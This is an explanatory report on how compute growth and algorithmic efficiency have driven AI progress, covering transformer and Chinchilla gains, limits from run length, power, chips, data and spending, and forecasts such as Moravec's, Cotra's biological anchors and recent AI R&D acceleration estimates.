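| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
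| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and both yield larger gains at larger scale. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison than the totals because the 22,000-fold gain covers only the years from 2014.

The experiments were very small. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and used about 10¹⁷ FLOP in training by the usual 6 × N × D rule, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% either way gives totals between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. An LSTM tuned more carefully at each size might also do better. The estimate of the Chinchilla gain assumes that developers had been following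 the older advice, and it uses constants that a later reconstruction found did not fit DeepMind's data.

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable, because the two large changes accounted for most of the gain in all these tests. This finding also supports a modified form of Sutton's lesson, since the most important innovation was the one that made the best use of extra compute.

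### Why the rate depends on the starting point

If an algorithm's advantage over an older one grows with compute, measured "algorithmic progress" can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each trains with more compute than the last. The progress measured across these models depends on the baseline. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, which means zero progress.

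The split between compute and algorithms also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend of 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, or about 5.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2023. If developers had first scaled up LSTMs and then switched to modern methods, the switch would have brought a 3,360-fold gain, and compute would account for 66% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If they had switched first, at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the switch would have brought only about a 20-fold gain. The rest would have come as they added compute, raising compute's share to 87%. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single right split, as with Fichte and colleagues' SAT solvers.

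Compute also affects which ideas researchers find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that at today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would soon notice an advantage they might have missed at a small scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many other ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Developers therefore have to test ideas on runs of a realistic size.

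Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute and progress have both grown steadily since 2019, which is consistent with this model but also with many others.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Models trained on the same amount of compute have improved over time, though more slowly than the headline rates of progress suggest. Algorithmic progress therefore does not depend entirely on growing compute.

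Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which covered larger training runs and found a higher total gain. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months, if compute grew as it did from 2017 to 2025, but 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. Forethought adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs probably depends on scale too. Two studies it cites estimate that gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, far above the 2-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

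In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. The newest design and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is about a third of what the two separate gains would give if they multiplied.

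This is good evidence that progress at fixed compute is real, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so they would have missed this source of progress. But Patel and Han's experiment was also small, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Patel and Han also think their test undervalues work on model design, which they believe helped mainly by keeping long runs on large clusters from breaking down, so that developers could use more compute.

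Larger models show faster efficiency gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and did much better on the MMLU exam questions. The improvement implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic credits better algorithms with most of the recent fall in loss. These cases are evidence against the claim that models improve only through larger training runs, but developers may still have needed large amounts of compute for the experiments that led to these discoveries.

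### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether more research effort could make up for a fixed supply of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that increase relative to the price change gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace missing compute, whereas if it is near 0, they achieve almost nothing without more compute.

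Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other depended on how they measured compute. When they measured it in FLOP, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so the two were good substitutes. They then measured it by how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

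Neither result is strong. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better data Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The number of large experiments in the second version therefore never changes, so its effect can't be estimated from the data. The assumed ratio also looks wrong for OpenAI. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of its research spending in 2024.

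The question matters because AI systems now do some of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2.3 to 3.7. If so, AI systems doing research could keep speeding up progress on existing hardware, as long as experiments don't need to grow with the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of human labor, or of compute for running or training models, could also hold progress back.

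Epoch AI argues that such estimates of the returns to research are too high because they leave out the gains from scaling up training compute. But they are also based on slower efficiency progress than Ho now thinks likely, which makes the returns look too low. Ho expects compute to be a strong but not absolute constraint, and suggests testing this more directly by looking at what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute.

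## How long the growth can last and what has been forecast from it

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run in five years will use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's largest. Most of that increase would have to come from longer runs, more chips and more money, all of which have limits.

### Run length

A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together by a factor of e^g a year, and the developer can't switch to better ones during the run. A run of L years then achieves an amount proportional to

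L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chip price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the longest worthwhile length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster. The limit is shorter if algorithms improve faster. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, the longest worthwhile run is only 4.6 months, which the trend passed in mid-2025.

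### Electric power

The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity per site has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

If Colossus 2 draws as much power per unit of computing capacity as OpenAI's data centers did at the end of 2025, it needs about 1.6 gigawatts. Four more years of doubling every 10 months would bring the largest site to about 45 gigawatts. All the world's AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the power consumption of New York state.

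Developers can avoid building such a site by splitting a run among several data centers, but they still need the same total power. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. To reach that size from about 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, the largest run would have to grow about 200-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

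### Chip production

GPT-6 Astra trained on GPUs with roughly the combined speed of 250,000 H100s. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its 2025 pace, it reached the equivalent of about 28 million H100s by mid-2026, so a training run that used every AI chip in the world could have been about 100 times as large.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. Starting from a hundredth of the chips, it would reach all of them in log 100 ÷ log 2, or 6.6 years. The limit would come sooner because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. If one run could never use more than a tenth of the world's chips, the growth could last only 3.3 years.

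Josh You of Epoch AI applied similar arithmetic to whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's capacity tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.

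### Data

Under the C4 scaling law, the best amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, so five times the compute calls for 2.2 times the text. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 57 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A run of 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need all of it. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level around the end of 2028.

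This limit is easier to get around than the others. Models learn almost as much from text repeated up to four times as from new text, so repetition would postpone the shortage by nearly two years. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, because models write their own attempts at problems, though developers still need good problems and reliable ways to grade the answers.

### Money

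Spending on AI chips and data centers would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to a May estimate (You, 2026). Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. This need not stop the growth at once. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

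The required spending becomes implausible a few years later. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power every year means quadrupling chip production. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's world output in 2032. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

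Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly, because a constant budget still buys more and better chips every year. But the 5-fold trend probably can't last far into the 2030s, and it could easily slow before 2030.

### How forecasters turn compute into dates

To forecast when AI will reach some ability, a forecaster can

1. choose the amount of compute the ability requires,
2. project how much a dollar will buy and how much developers will spend, and
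3. find the year in which the affordable compute reaches the required amount.

If spending and price-performance grow at steady rates, the wait is

years = ln(required compute ÷ current compute) / ln(spending growth × price-performance growth)

Better algorithms shorten the wait by lowering the requirement each year, so their growth rate multiplies the other two.

Suppose an ability requires 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest run. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold each year, developers will reach that level in 4.3 years. With cheaper chips alone, they would need 17 years. An error in the estimated requirement also matters less when growth is fast. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date moves back by 1.4 years at the faster rate and by almost six at the slower one.

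### Moravec's forecast of brain-speed computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a simple version of this method in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

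The predicted hardware arrived on time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and launched at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Instructions and floating-point operations are not quite the same, but the difference is too small to invalidate the prediction.

Fast hardware alone did not produce humanlike ability, however, because a computer also needs training. A brain performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 6 × 10²² operations in 20 years. Training GPT-3 took five times as many, and the model was still far from matching an adult.

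### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, based a 2020 forecast on training compute instead of speed. She asked when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation required from several biological comparisons, or anchors. These ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. Combining the estimates, she forecast even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.

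The table compares Cotra's main inputs with later estimates.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $0.3 to $0.7 billion |
| Growth in spending after that | 1.4× a year | 2.4× to 3.5× a year, before 2026 |
| Growth in price-performance | 1.3× a year | 1.5× a year |
| Progress in algorithms | 1.3× to 1.4× a year | 2.8× a year, or as much as 10× |

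The cost estimates for 2025 extend the trends in training costs from GPT-4. Cotra's figure for that year was somewhat high, but all her growth rates look too low. Together, those rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, almost three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. At that pace, the growth Cotra expected between 2025 and 2050 would happen by about 2034.

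That recalculation keeps Cotra's uncertain estimate of the requirement and assumes the 5-fold trend lasts eight more years, which is doubtful given the limits on chips and money. But the inputs were clearly too cautious, and in 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

Forecasters still use the method but set the requirement in other ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It originally inferred this from the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call that approach badly flawed because nobody knows what task length corresponds to replacing a programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

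### Predictions that growth would slow

Neil Thompson, whose team measured the effect of computing power in five fields, was among those who expected the costs of deep learning to limit its progress. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), he and three colleagues estimated how much more compute each improvement on standard tests would take, and called progress that depended on such increases unsustainable. In a 2021 article, they estimated that reducing the error on ImageNet to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

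Results in image classification have fitted that warning fairly well. The lowest error rate, counting only a program's first guess, was about 11.5% in 2020 and still about 9% in 2022. But developers moved on to language models and paid for much larger training runs. If the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, its final training run cost 10 to 20 times as much as GPT-4's. Thompson and colleagues were right that costs would rise, but they underestimated how much companies would pay. They had also allowed that more efficient methods might keep progress going.

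In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University extended OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. They found that within about five years the largest model would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They concluded that the trend would have to break and that progress would depend more on better algorithms. Lyzhov had shown in 2021 that the trend had already broken, though training compute kept growing far faster than chips improved.

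### How many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP

Some laws apply only to models above a training-compute threshold, so regulators need to know how many models will cross it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 used 10²⁶.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. It projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, price-performance and run length, then draws the compute of other models at random from the historical spread below the largest. A conservative scenario, with investment leveling off and few companies at the frontier, gave about 10 models, and an aggressive one gave 80. The three scenarios' projections for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models.

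*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It estimates the total compute that developers will use and divides it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's median forecast for the same date is about 120, well within that range. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because both forecasts rely on the same database.

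Epoch AI's median forecast for the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is probably too high, and the conservative forecast of 10 looks closer, though too few developers disclose their training compute for a firm count. Only two public models were above that threshold in April 2025. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as developers turned to post-training, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the threshold.

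A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to be trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

### How slower compute growth could delay new abilities

Whitfill and colleagues used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate.

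In one model, AI abilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which depends on compute for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows improvement in abilities by limiting both the size of training runs and the pace of research. If growth in compute halves on a logarithmic scale, so does growth in the time horizon.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More difficult goals are delayed longer because more of the work remains when growth slows.

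As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate over about four orders of magnitude, though the rise appeared to level off for the largest models. The result supports one part of the theory but does not show whether compute drives algorithmic progress.

Recent data fit the proportional rule less well. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons for models released from 2024 onward have doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI's compute should also have grown about tenfold a year under the rule, but its data-center capacity grew only about fourfold. The switch to reasoning models could explain a temporary burst of progress, in which case compute might still set the long-term rate. But compute growth alone evidently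 can't predict progress over a year or two.

### What if AI speeds up the research?

The AI Futures Project's newest forecast relies mainly on faster research rather than larger training runs. Its main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

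Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with the fastest progress had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations put this milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028.

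The evidence is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. *Quickly, There's No Time*, which takes the danger of rapid progress seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which

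research speed ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone then speeds up research by 46%, and doubling compute alone by 37%. If the growth in research compute is counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use compute too. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, so Tadepalli's objection is serious.

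The two forecasts differ mainly over whether AI researchers can make progress without ever larger experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume they can't, and say their forecast would fail if they could. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Ramez Naam's argument that diminishing returns will make further acceleration require exponentially more compute and money. If Naam is right, limits on chips and spending would eventually hold back AI researchers too. But even a few years of faster research before then could bring large advances.

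### Political limits

Developers or governments may slow training before a shortage of chips or money does. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

Delays of this length have a modest direct effect on compute. If training compute is growing fivefold a year, starting a run six weeks late leaves it about 17% lower on a given date than it would have been, and a 90-day delay leaves it about a third lower. Delays before every new generation would add up, and could matter more if AI does much of the research.

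*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the postponement, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and letting outside evaluators check the figures. The AI Futures Project has also called for verified disclosures of this kind, which would show outsiders how much compute goes to experiments and internal use as well as to final training runs.
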